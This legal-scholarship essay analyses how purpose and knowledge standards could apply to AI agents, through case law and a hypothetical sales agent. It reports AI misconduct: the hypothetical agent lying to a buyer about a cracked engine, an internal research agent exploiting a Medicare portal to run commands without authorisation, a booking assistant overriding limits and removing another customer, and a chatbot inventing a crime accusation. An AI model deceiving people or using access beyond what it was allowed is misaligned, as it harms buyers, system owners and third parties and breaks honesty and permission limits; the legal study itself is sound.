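# Attributing intent to AI agents under intent-based legal standards

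## What purpose and knowledge mean in law, and why AI agents are a hard case

Many legal rules apply only to someone who acted with a particular state of mind. Taking another diner's coat from a restaurant is theft if the taker knew it was someone else's and meant to keep it, but not if they mistook it for their own. Lawyers call the prohibited act or result the *actus reus* of an offence, and the required mental state the *mens rea*. Both concepts developed for human defendants. AI agents are systems that pursue a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as sending messages or running code, with little human direction. They can now do things that would be crimes or civil wrongs if a person did them with the relevant state of mind, but lawyers disagree about what, if anything, should count as that state of mind in a machine.

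Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, argue that AI agents lack intentions and would instead apply objective standards of conduct. Other scholars would infer intent from an agent's behaviour and function. A third group, which wants agents designed to obey the law, would combine several kinds of evidence. The dispute is hard to follow without the legal definitions of purpose and knowledge, which are narrower than the everyday meanings.

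### Four levels of fault

In the United States, the usual starting point is section 2.02 of the Model Penal Code, a template for criminal statutes. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, adopted the Code in 1962, and many states have since copied parts of it. The Code has four levels of fault, and the definition of each varies slightly depending on whether it applies to a fact (the coat belongs to someone else) or a result (someone dies).

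| Level | As to a fact | As to a result |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The actor is aware of it, or believes or hopes that it exists | Causing it is the actor's conscious object |
| Knowledge | The actor is aware that it exists | The actor is aware that it is practically certain to follow |
| Recklessness | The actor consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it exists | The actor consciously disregards such a risk that it will follow |
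| Negligence | The actor should be aware of such a risk | The actor should be aware of such a risk |

A standard classroom case shows the difference between purpose and knowledge. A man blows up an aeroplane in flight to collect the insurance on its cargo. He would be pleased if the passengers survived, but he is practically certain that they will die. He therefore kills them knowingly but not purposely. The distinction rarely matters for murder, but it matters a good deal for complicity, where the Code generally requires a purpose to promote or facilitate the other person's crime.

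For recklessness, the actor must have noticed the risk, and a jury must find that ignoring it was a gross deviation from what a law-abiding person would have done. Only negligence requires no particular mental state, because the actor is judged against what a reasonable person would have noticed. Recklessness is the Model Penal Code's minimum when a statute names no level of culpability, so a prosecutor under the Code must usually prove something about the defendant's own mind.

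Tort law, which governs civil claims for harm, defines intent differently. Under the Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a person intends a consequence if he acts with the purpose of producing it or knows that it is substantially certain to result. Under this definition, the bomber intends the deaths. In *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), a five-year-old boy moved a chair as a woman was about to sit in it. The Washington Supreme Court held that this was battery if he knew with substantial certainty that she would try to sit where the chair had been, even if he did not mean to hurt her or play a trick on her.

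Contract law depends even less on private thoughts. *The Phantom Agent*, a law article on machine intent by Gervais and Nay, uses the example of *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), in which a Virginia court enforced the sale of a farm against a seller who swore he had been joking. The court relied on what his words and conduct reasonably conveyed to the buyer. The article also cites American electronic commerce statutes under which software can form a binding contract without a human watching, because the decision to deploy it supplies the intent. "Legal intent" therefore covers at least two tests that depend on the actor's mind and one that mostly does not.

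### How courts establish what they cannot observe

Courts cannot observe a purpose directly, so they infer it from outward signs such as what the defendant had read, what he stood to gain, and whether he hid the evidence afterwards. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), a man had collected spent bomb casings from an Air Force practice range and sold them as scrap. He said he had thought they were abandoned. Gervais and Nay cite the case to show that courts ordinarily infer criminal intent from circumstantial evidence and need not look into anyone's mind. That reading is correct but incomplete, because the Supreme Court reversed the conviction on the ground that the trial judge had kept the jury from deciding what Morissette actually believed. The jury could use outward evidence to determine his belief, but not as a substitute for it. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Court also barred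 judges from telling juries that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their acts, though jurors may still reach that conclusion about a particular defendant.

A court infers a mental state such as knowledge when it concludes from evidence that the actor had it, and imputes one when it treats the actor as having it whether or not the actor did.

Wilful blindness is a borderline case of knowledge. A courier who suspects there are drugs in the car and deliberately doesn't look in the boot cannot escape liability by saying that he never knew. Under the Code, awareness of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowledge of it, unless the person actually believes that it does not exist. Under the stricter test the Supreme Court set in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case about a copied deep fryer, the defendant must believe there is a high probability that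 the fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The doctrine extends "knowledge" beyond its ordinary meaning, but a court still has to find that a person actually suspected the truth.

Courts openly impute employees' intent to corporations. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), an assistant traffic manager had arranged illegal rebates on sugar shipments. The railroad objected that convicting the company would punish innocent shareholders. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction, reasoning that a company that authorizes an employee to set rates can be held responsible for his acts and intent when he uses that authority. The modern federal rule grew from this decision. It makes a corporation criminally liable for what an employee does within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit.

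*United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) went further. On 31 occasions a customer withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than that sum. The bank had a duty to report cash withdrawals above $10,000 and did not report these. Perhaps no single employee both saw the transactions and understood the duty. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew, and the appeals court approved. For wilfulness, the other element of the offence, the appeals court looked to the employees' own intent and the bank's flagrant indifference to its duties, rather than adding up what employees knew. Other courts have been wary of the doctrine. In a 2010 case under the False Claims Act, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused to let a jury combine pieces of innocent knowledge into a guilty corporate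 state of mind. Mihailis Diamantis, a scholar of corporate crime, would rather have jurors infer the corporation's own state of mind from its conduct.

Gervais and Nay treat corporate guilt as proof of how far criminal law has already moved from individual minds. It has moved some way, but both of these cases still relied on human mental states. The railroad's intent came from a traffic manager, and the bank's pooled knowledge came from tellers and their supervisors, each of whom knew something in the ordinary sense.

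### A van with a cracked engine block

Suppose the owner of a van tells an AI agent to sell it for the best price. The agent has the service record, which shows a cracked engine block. It tells a buyer that the engine has no known faults, and the buyer pays the price of a van in good condition.

The false statement is the *actus reus*, which requires no mental state. But "no known faults" is itself a claim about knowledge, so it might be literally true of the owner if the owner never read the record. A buyer would take it to mean that nothing in the seller's papers points to a fault, and in that ordinary sense it is false.

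Whether the agent knew the statement was false is a separate question. The agent had the record, which is evidence that it knew, but having access to a fact is not the same as knowing it. A record can sit in an agent's files without affecting anything the agent writes, just as a document can sit unread in a human salesman's drawer.

The instruction to get the best price supplies a lawful purpose, which is to obtain money. Theft by deception under the Code requires more. The actor must purposely obtain property by deception, which includes purposely creating a false impression. A prosecutor would therefore have to show that the false sentence was chosen as a means of getting the price, and was not a careless summary or a stock phrase from other advertisements.

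Criminal law and tort law classify the buyer's loss differently. Even if nobody wanted the loss, a buyer who pays a sound van's price for one with a cracked engine block is practically certain to be worse off. An actor who foresaw this caused the loss knowingly under the Code and intentionally in tort. The tort of fraud does not require even foresight of the loss. It usually requires that the actor knew the statement was false, or did not believe it was true, and made it to get someone to rely on it.

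If a human salesman had done all this, a jury would probably not be out for long.

### Nobody to charge

Criminal law has long convicted people who commit crimes through a child or some other innocent intermediary. The intermediary needs no guilty mind because the person behind the crime has one. The case would be easy if the owner of the van had wanted the false statement, but the owner may have neither wanted it nor known of it.

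A prosecutor cannot simply charge the agent either. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues write in *Law-Following AI* that the modern legal system "always aims its commands at human beings" and regulates even states and companies through the people who act for them. They point out that animals can act but cannot break the law. They want to place legal duties directly on AI agents, and they expect the objection that something without mental states cannot breach a duty defined by a mental state.

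Existing corporate doctrines do not solve this problem. *New York Central* lets a court attribute an employee's intent to the employer, and *Bank of New England* lets it combine the knowledge of several people. Neither lets a court create a mental state that no one in the chain had. If the agent's grasp of the service record does not count as knowledge, there is no knowledge to attribute to the owner, or to a dealership that runs a hundred such agents.

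The buyer can still claim for breach of warranty, which requires no guilty mind, and under the contract rules above the owner is probably bound by what the agent wrote. But a fraud charge, and with it the possibility of punishment, depends on intent. Small cases with this structure already occur. ASD (2026), the Australian government's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, highlighted a news report about a user who asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve places beyond the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and the agent could not undo.

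### The Medicare portal

A larger case came in June 2026, again in Australia. Drawing on documents tabled in parliament, Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI was using an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government health body. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI had documented the incident internally by 12 August and emailed the agency responsible on 10 September.

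The law firm Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* names two offences in the Australian Criminal Code that could apply to such breaches, sections 477.2 and 478.1. Under section 478.1, a prosecutor must prove that a person intentionally caused unauthorised access to, or modification of, restricted data and knew it was unauthorised. If a human researcher had failed to get in one way and then found a flaw that let them in another way, a jury could infer both intent and knowledge from that sequence. But OpenAI says its models took "actions we did not intend", according to Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026). Blaine Hattie, a lawyer whom the magazine interviewed, called AI agents "a poor fit for offences of this kind". In his view, an agent has no legal personality and so cannot hold intent or knowledge, which leaves the prosecutor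 to prove fault in the person or company that deployed it. He expected that to be very difficult where the operator neither directed nor foresaw the act. Dana McKay, a computing academic at RMIT University, thought it "a bit disingenuous" to call the behaviour misaligned when the models "are programmed to overcome obstacles".

Unlike American federal law, Australian law lets a court attribute intention or knowledge to a company whose corporate culture encouraged, tolerated or led to the offence (section 12.3 of the same Code). McKay's remark comes close to that argument, but a prosecutor would have to make it in court, and nobody has announced a prosecution.

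Officials have said little about intent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised in September that an inquiry would look at whether OpenAI could face criminal charges (Broadband Breakfast, *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister*, 2026). His department asked the reviewers whether current offences and penalties were sufficient, but did not mention fault (PM&C, *Terms of Reference*). By November it was still unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law (ABC News, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), citing the *Guardian*, reports that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties. When reporters asked Albanese whether the company had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly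 (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The government has not published the review's findings, so the lack of charges may be due to intent, the kind of data involved or something else.

Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, came closest of any minister to addressing the question when he said that nobody should be able to argue that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". The reviewers recommended that the government consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies whose models engage in harmful conduct. A conviction for the offence as described would depend on whether the company took reasonable steps, and a prosecutor would not have to show that anyone meant to enter the portal.

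### Looking for the knowledge in the programmer

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide what a program's owner "knew" when the program made a contract. Both sides of the disputed trades were automated. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. After an oversight by its staff, the exchange's own quoting software stopped producing orders and the market on the platform dried up. B2C2, a trading firm, had a program with a fallback price for such moments, and it sold ether for bitcoin at roughly 250 times the going rate to customers whose positions the platform was closing automatically. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the trades were void for mistake. That defence depended on whether B2C2 had known that the other side was mistaken, but no human at B2C2 had been watching the trades.

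The majority looked to the programmer's state of mind. It asked whether, at any time from writing the program up to the trades, he knew that anyone accepting such a price could only be acting under a mistake, and whether he had set out to exploit that. He had included the fallback price mainly to protect against missing data. The majority found no such knowledge, and B2C2 kept its claim for breach of contract.

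The judges relied on the program being deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input. This makes sense for B2C2's software, because a man had chosen the price and when it would apply, so his reasons were the reasons for the trade. But determinism matters less than it seems, because a language model can also be run so that it gives the same answer every time, and its programmers would still not have written that answer. They choose the training data and training procedure, which produce the model's behaviour. Gervais and Nay stress that current systems generate plans and intermediate goals that nobody specified in advance. The trial judge in *Quoine* had already limited his reasoning to machines that lack anything like a mind of their own.

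The majority's method gives an odd result when applied to the van. The developer trained the model before the van was for sale and knew nothing about its engine. The owner typed one instruction. A court could question both and conclude that nobody knew of the crack, although the service record was in the agent's files when it wrote to the buyer.

Jonathan Mance, the only dissenting judge in *Quoine*, asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, rather than what the programmer knew. He concluded that such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

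## The case for objective standards in place of intent

A court could answer Mance's question about the reasonable trader without finding out what anyone at B2C2 had thought. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, want the law of AI to use objective standards like this one generally. If AI agents have no intentions, as they argue, a business that replaced a salesman with an agent might escape liability for a false statement that would have made it liable if the salesman had lied. They think using software instead of a person should not lower anyone's duty of care.

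They see the software as acting for people, and they want to hold those people responsible rather than the software itself. A person can become liable for what it does on their behalf, for training or supervising it carelessly, or for hosting it for others when a reasonable person would know it may cause harm.

### Two remedies

Ayres and Balkin propose that courts presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They also propose that where a human defendant would be liable only for acting recklessly, knowingly or purposefully, courts instead ask whether the people who designed, maintained or deployed the program took reasonable care. Where a human is already held to a standard of reasonable care or higher, as a trustee is, the same standard would apply when a program does the work.

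The presumption retains intent but imputes it to a program once someone proves that a consequence was foreseeable, which Ayres and Balkin openly call ascription. It also goes further than the passage they cite in support from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which uses the substantial-certainty test. Foreseeability is much easier to prove than substantial certainty. A driver who reads a text message at the wheel can foresee a crash, but a court would not find that he intended one.

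*Sandstrom* poses another difficulty, because it bars much the same presumption against a human defendant. A defender of the presumption could reply that a program has no right to a fair trial. That reply works if only a civil claim is at stake. But if a prosecutor used the presumption to convict the person who deployed the program, that person could raise Sandstrom's objection.

The reasonable-care remedy is easier to fit into existing law. In American copyright law, for example, a wilful infringer can owe up to $150,000 per work, but Ayres and Balkin argue that a language model cannot infringe wilfully. They would let a company claim fair use, a defence to infringement, if it took reasonable steps to prevent copying, such as filters that block output too close to the training text.

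### Liberty and the guilty mind

Ayres and Balkin think the best reason to require a guilty mind is to protect human liberty. People who might be punished for an innocent mistake will also avoid lawful and useful conduct. Their main example is *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), in which a man had repeatedly sent menacing messages to a singer. The Supreme Court required the state to show that he was at least reckless about whether she would take them as threats. Justice Elena Kagan accepted that this would shield some speech the state could otherwise punish, but thought the tradeoff was justified. For a similar reason, American defamation law requires public figures to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Ayres and Balkin argue that software has no such liberty to protect, and that fear of a lawsuit cannot deter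 it from speaking.

This argument is persuasive about software, but Ayres and Balkin themselves say that the real parties are always human beings, and fear of lawsuits can influence the people who run AI companies. A developer that owes damages for careless falsehoods about politicians has a reason to make its model refuse questions about them, which would deprive users of true answers as well as false ones. Ayres and Balkin reply that First Amendment protection is generally the same whether a court starts from the speaker's rights or the listener's. But if so, a company could still invoke its users' rights to ask for the actual-malice rule.

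The argument for objective standards is weakest in criminal law. Ordinary tort law can make a company pay for careless design, but convicting one of its engineers of fraud for that carelessness would remove the protection that mental elements exist to give people, who, unlike AI agents, can lose their liberty.

### Two chatbot cases

Ayres and Balkin work out their proposal most fully for defamation. They compare a language model that outputs false accusations of crime to a defectively designed product rather than to a reckless journalist, because the model does not investigate before publishing as a journalist should. Designers would have to choose training data carefully, test and filter the output, and warn users, though a warning alone would not excuse bad design. Their essay cites the American radio host Mark Walters's suit against OpenAI, which a Georgia court has since decided.

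In May 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, gave ChatGPT a link to a legal complaint and asked for a summary. ChatGPT answered that it could not open links. When he persisted, it produced a summary that falsely described the complaint as accusing Walters of embezzling from a gun-rights foundation. Riehl realised the error within about an hour and a half. Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial in May 2025. According to a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), she found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, that Walters had not shown even negligence, and that he had admitted suffering no damage.

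Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it makes things up. Cason answered that holding OpenAI liable on that basis would be strict liability, in a passage quoted in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to reduce errors led the industry, and Walters did not rebut this. On actual malice, Cason found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing that the output would probably be false, according to AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025).

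Like the majority in *Quoine*, the court asked what people knew about something a machine had done with no one watching. Ayres and Balkin criticize this gap, but the negligence standard they prefer did not help Walters either. Goldman's blog warns against drawing much from such a weak case, and adds that a company of OpenAI's size in effect sets its own industry standard.

Two days after the Walters ruling, a federal judge in Florida addressed whether a chatbot's output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the company behind an app on which her 14-year-old son had spent months talking to chatbots that played fictional characters before he died by suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", as Courthouse News reported. In *Proceedings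 of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues note that she took seriously the view that protected speech must come from a human who chose to express something.

That partly supports the idea that software has no speech to chill. Conway limited her ruling to "this stage" of the case and let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbots' speech, according to the Free Speech Center. The case later settled, so it produced no final ruling on either point. Conway had allowed the product liability claims to proceed. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, and Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that she did so for failure to allege outrageous conduct by the defendants, not for lack of intent.

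### Whose conduct, and compared with what?

An AI agent can meet an objective standard that the people behind it fail, but Ayres and Balkin write as if holding the agent to such a standard were the same as holding those people to one. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan imagines a model that tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is edible. If the model took the answer from a database its developer supplied, the model may have behaved reasonably, while the developer may have been careless in supplying the database. Ramakrishnan concludes that the case should depend on the developer's care.

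A court that does judge the agent's own conduct needs a standard to compare it with, and the obvious choice is the conduct of an ordinary careful person. In *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, Rane (2024) urges researchers to build models that meet this standard. She cites a Canadian tribunal that held an airline liable for information its chatbot had made up, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate. This reasoning is very close to what Ayres and Balkin want.

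A standard based on ordinary people is easy to meet in tasks that machines do better. Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, would call an algorithm negligent if its injury rate exceeds the combined rate for all actors, human and AI, who engage in the same type of conduct. Suppose human drivers cover 90 million miles with 180 injuries and automated cars cover 10 million with 10. The combined rate is 1.9 injuries per million miles, so an automated car model with a rate of 1.5 passes. If automated cars later cover 90 million of the 100 million miles and both groups keep their old rates, the combined rate falls to 1.1 and the same model fails. Diamantis considers this tightening an advantage.

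Ramakrishnan doubts that such baselines suit general-purpose systems. If nearly every doctor relies on the same diagnostic model, the model's error rate is the profession's, so it can hardly be worse than average. If a household assistant malfunctions and the house burns down, there is no obvious group of humans to compare it with. Fraud raises a further problem because it concerns a particular statement, whereas an injury rate describes a system over many cases. Used-van sellers have a reputation for dishonesty, and an agent that lied about engines less often than they do would meet the standard.

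O'Keefe and colleagues also describe a two-part test, under which the more reasonably the AI behaved, the less care the law requires of its developer. Karni Chagal-Feferkorn, a co-author, had earlier argued that courts could hold self-learning systems to a "reasonable algorithm" standard. The two-part test would protect a developer whose system made a defensible choice that turned out badly. Unfortunately, it would also help the developer in the mushroom example, where the model behaved well because it relied on a careless supplier.

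### Do models judge reasonableness as people do?

Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, repeated three published experiments on lay judgment, using language models in place of people, and collected nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. Each answer came from a separate session, so a model could not adjust its answers to match earlier ones. In half of the negligence trials, Arbel told the model to play a person with a specified age, income and political views.

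The negligence experiment copied one from Jaeger's *The Empirical Reasonable Person* (2021), which asked 99 people to judge four accidents in which someone failed to take a precaution. Jaeger varied whether 90% or 10% of people took that precaution, and whether it was cheap or expensive. Arbel gave the same scenarios to seven models, for 5,544 planned responses. The table shows how many points each change added to the negligence score on a 21-point scale.

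| Who judged | Precaution common rather than rare | Precaution cheap rather than expensive |
|---|---|---|
| People (Jaeger) | 4.98 | 1.11 (not statistically significant) |
| Models playing a person (Arbel) | 9.71 | 4.41 |
| Models with no role (Arbel) | 8.50 | 6.75 |

Legal and economic texts give the most weight to cost, but Jaeger's participants gave the most weight to custom, as did six of the seven models when they played a person, though the models exaggerated the effects of both. In the consent experiment, people thought a lie about reward points mattered more to a shopper than a lie about what the product was, yet they saw more consent in the reward-points case. The pooled answers of eight models followed the same pattern, but the difference in consent was only 0.35 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.04 for people.

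These results suggest that a model can often predict which facts will sway a jury, but is less reliable at predicting by how much. They do not show that an agent will behave reasonably. Jaeger's human result matters more for Ayres and Balkin's proposal. The law treats custom only as evidence of reasonable care, but Jaeger's participants gave it far more weight. If jurors judge care mainly by what others usually do, AI developers will partly set the standard for their own conduct.

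### Knowledge, purpose and fraud

Reasonableness often depends on what the actor knew. A seller who calls an engine sound acts reasonably if the engine's papers support the claim, but unreasonably if he has just read that the block is cracked. Ayres and Balkin acknowledge this in their summary for an Oxford law blog, which describes actors as intending foreseeable consequences "given the state of their knowledge". A court could instead ask what a careful actor should have known, as negligence law usually does, or examine what the developer knew, using ordinary evidence such as emails and test results. Proof may still be hard to find. Lior (2024) notes in *Holding AI Accountable* that AI companies often say they cannot know how an algorithm reached a harmful decision.

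A negligence rule may also treat a planned deception and an honest error alike. This is probably fine for compensation, since the buyer of the van loses the same money either way, but preventing a recurrence requires a different fix in each case. If the agent never retrieved the service record, better retrieval solves the problem, but it would not remove a learned tendency to lie when lying raises the price. Ayres and Balkin could answer that a duty to test and update covers both problems. Ramakrishnan would let a plaintiff reach a jury without further proof of carelessness when a model's behaviour closely resembles an intentional tort or crime, but a court would first have to tell deceit from error to apply that rule.

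Some conduct is unlawful only because of its purpose. A shopkeeper may withdraw $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday because he needs the cash, but he commits a federal offence if he splits the withdrawals to stop the bank from reporting them. If an AI agent handles the money, a duty to make reasonable withdrawals would not distinguish the two cases. The presumption would make things worse. Every $9,000 withdrawal would look like evasion, because it is foreseeable that the bank will not report it. Legislators could require agents to report split withdrawals themselves. That might work well, but they would need a new rule for each offence of this kind.

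Vicarious liability makes an employer answer for an employee's wrong, but it requires a wrong, and an agent without knowledge or intent cannot commit fraud. The victim could rely on Ayres and Balkin's presumption to supply the missing intent, or sue the people behind the agent for their own carelessness. Ramakrishnan shows why suing the developer for carelessness may fail. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender lost money by relying on a careless audit of another company and could not recover from the auditors, because American law generally imposes no duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan compares the developer of a fraudulent agent to a stock trader whose escaped parrot gives out share tips, and under the existing rule neither owes a duty to the people who lose money.

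Ramakrishnan would create a new duty for developers to take care not to release agents whose conduct would be an intentional tort or crime if a human did it. A court would then have to decide whether to look for the mental element in the agent or assume it. He thinks a court could look for it without much difficulty. He directly rejects Ayres and Balkin's premise, arguing that an agent that can pursue ends in service of its goals can have an intention in the relevant sense, whether or not it is conscious.

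### Reasonable care and the van

Ayres and Balkin would presume that an AI agent intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions. If a seller's agent falsely writes that an engine has no known faults, the buyer will foreseeably believe it and pay too much, so the agent is presumed to have intended that result. But fraud usually also requires knowing that the statement is false, which this presumption does not establish. A court would also have to presume that an agent knows whatever is in its files, and Ayres and Balkin do not propose that.

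Their other remedy avoids the problem by asking whether the owner took reasonable care. This owner gave the agent one instruction and did not read its messages. A jury might forgive that in a private seller, especially if most people who sell through agents do the same. A dealership with a hundred agents has less excuse, because it could check a sample of their messages against the service records at little expense. *Ultramares* is mainly an obstacle to suing the developer, because the buyer's contract is with the seller. The developer may never have tested whether the agent tells the truth when the truth lowers the price.

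It is less clear what the seller would be liable for. If carelessness is enough for fraud, the law treats an owner who forgot to check a message the same as a salesman who lied. If carelessness supports only a negligence claim, a dealership that replaces its salesmen with agents avoids liability for fraud in cases like this one, which is the kind of advantage Ayres and Balkin set out to prevent.

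## The case for reading intent from behaviour and function

A dealership could not escape fraud claims by replacing its salesmen with AI agents if a court could find that the agent itself meant to deceive. Several scholars think a court could make that finding without deciding whether machines are conscious. Their main philosophical source is the American Daniel Dennett, who argued that people attribute beliefs and desires because doing so lets them predict behaviour.

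### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett introduced the intentional stance in *Intentional Systems* (1971), using the example of a chess-playing computer. From the physical stance, an observer could in principle predict the computer's next move from the state of its circuits and the laws of physics. From the design stance, the observer ignores the circuits and assumes that the program will run as written, just as people expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. Neither method helps an opponent during a game against a good program. The opponent does better to take the intentional stance and assume that the computer wants to win, knows the position and will choose a sensible move.

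In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett argued that if treating a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires reliably predicts a wide range of its behaviour, the system really does have beliefs. Critics replied that even a thermostat would then believe the room is cold. Dennett accepted that a thermostat differs from a person only in degree, but courts need a firmer distinction. In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), the philosopher Samir Chopra and the lawyer Laurence White proposed that a system has an intention if ascribing one is regularly the most useful way to explain and predict what it does. A thermostat fails this test because "it switches on below 19 degrees" is a shorter and better explanation.

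But an explanation can be useful to one person and not to another. The van's buyer has only the agent's messages to go on, while a developer with good interpretability tools might predict the agent better from its internal computations. Read literally, the test would mean that an agent loses its intentions as its makers come to understand it. Dennett answered this problem by imagining Martians who could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords from physics alone. They would still miss something real if they did not see that he was placing an order, which he could have done with countless other movements. A court could follow Dennett by asking whether a purpose explains the conduct, even if an expert could also explain it without one.

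A functional account of intent requires an inner state that plays the role of an intention, so successful prediction of an agent's behaviour is not enough. According to the philosopher Michael Bratman, an intention settles what the agent will do, leads it to look for ways to do it, and rules out incompatible plans. Suppose an agent took every reply from a table that listed an answer to every possible conversation. Someone using the intentional stance might predict its replies perfectly, but a functionalist would say that it intended nothing, because no plan guided it. Nobody could build such a table, but the example shows why a functionalist needs evidence about what happens inside the agent as well as about its behaviour.

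### What did the van agent intend?

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intent precisely enough to calculate. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had the outcome been guaranteed under it. For example, if Alice waters her plants but wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway, she intends to make them grow.

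Suppose the buyer will pay $20,000 for the van if he believes the engine is sound and $12,000 if the agent tells him the truth, and the agent's only objective is a high price.

| What is guaranteed | Price if the agent lies | Price if it is honest | Does it intend this outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $20,000 | $12,000 | – |
| The buyer believes the engine is sound | $20,000 | $20,000 | Yes |
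| The buyer faces a repair bill | $20,000 | $12,000 | No |

If the buyer were going to believe the engine was sound whatever the agent wrote, honesty would pay the agent as much as lying. The agent therefore lied to produce that belief. If the repair bill were certain whatever the agent wrote, honesty would still pay $8,000 less than lying, so the bill was not part of the agent's reason for lying, even if the agent foresaw it.

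The full definition has three conditions. First, the outcome must belong to a set of outcomes, each fixed in particular circumstances that include the actual ones. Second, when that set is fixed as it would be under the lie, some available alternative must have an expected payoff at least as high as the lie's. Third, no smaller set may pass the same test. The false belief passes by itself, because once it is fixed, the alternative and the lie both have an expected payoff of $20,000. Adding the repair bill leaves the two payoffs equal, but the third condition excludes the bill because the belief was enough. Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision affects the outcome and the outcome affects its payoff. An agent that cares only about the price therefore can't intend the repair bill, because the bill doesn't affect its payoff.

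To apply the definition, a court would have to know what the agent was trying to achieve, what it believed would happen, and what else it could have done. The result also depends on how someone draws the model. The agent intends the buyer to pay $20,000, but if the model treats his $8,000 overpayment as a separate consequence of the price, the agent does not intend the overpayment. A jury would hardly accept that distinction.

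The calculation also does not show deceit, because the same arithmetic applies to an honest seller of a sound van, who wants the buyer to believe that the engine is sound. Fraud also requires knowledge that the statement is false, which needs a separate test. Chopra and White hold, roughly, that an agent knows a fact if it has ready access to the information and can use it to do its job. The van agent would pass this test if the owner asked what needed repairing and it named the engine block. That would be good evidence, though it would not prove that the agent used the fact when it wrote to the buyer.

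### Side effects

Ward and colleagues deliberately leave out side effects that an agent foresees but does not want, but courts must consider them because knowledge is enough for many offences. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, therefore defines oblique intent, which is close to knowledge in the Model Penal Code. An agent obliquely intends a side effect if, in its own estimate, the effect is almost certain to follow from its action or from the success of its aim. An agent that knew of the crack would obliquely intend the repair bill even if it expected the buyer to see through the lie, because the bill is nearly certain if the lie works.

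Ashton's definition of direct intent is too broad, however, because it does not require an agent to aim at a result. It only requires that the agent could foresee and observe the result and had an alternative less likely to cause it. Under that definition, a driver who reads a text message at the wheel directly intends a crash. Ashton defends the definition with the example of someone who fires a gun at another person's head, but in that case the harm is very likely as well as foreseeable.

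### Inferring goals from experiments

Nobody can directly observe an agent's goals, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test, in which an experimenter guarantees an outcome and watches whether the agent changes what it does. They apply it to software that other researchers had trained to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin in front of the player, it ignored the coin and ran on to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. A version trained with coins in many places did respond to the change.

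The behavioural test and the original definition agree under two assumptions: the agent always makes the best available choice, however the experimenter changes its situation, and it keeps to its original behaviour only when that is strictly better than the alternatives. The second assumption matters in the van case because, once the buyer's belief is guaranteed, lying and honesty both bring $20,000. An indifferent agent might go on lying, and the test would then fail to detect its intention. A small cost to lying, such as the risk of a refund, would break the tie in favour of honesty.

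A more serious difficulty is that several goals can explain the same behaviour. In one demonstration, OpenAI's GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. But GPT-4 may not have recognised the recipe until the user named the explosive, or it may have recognised the recipe and given more weight to avoiding harm because the user named the explosive. Ward and colleagues think the teaching was unintentional if the first explanation is right, and may have been intentional if the second is.

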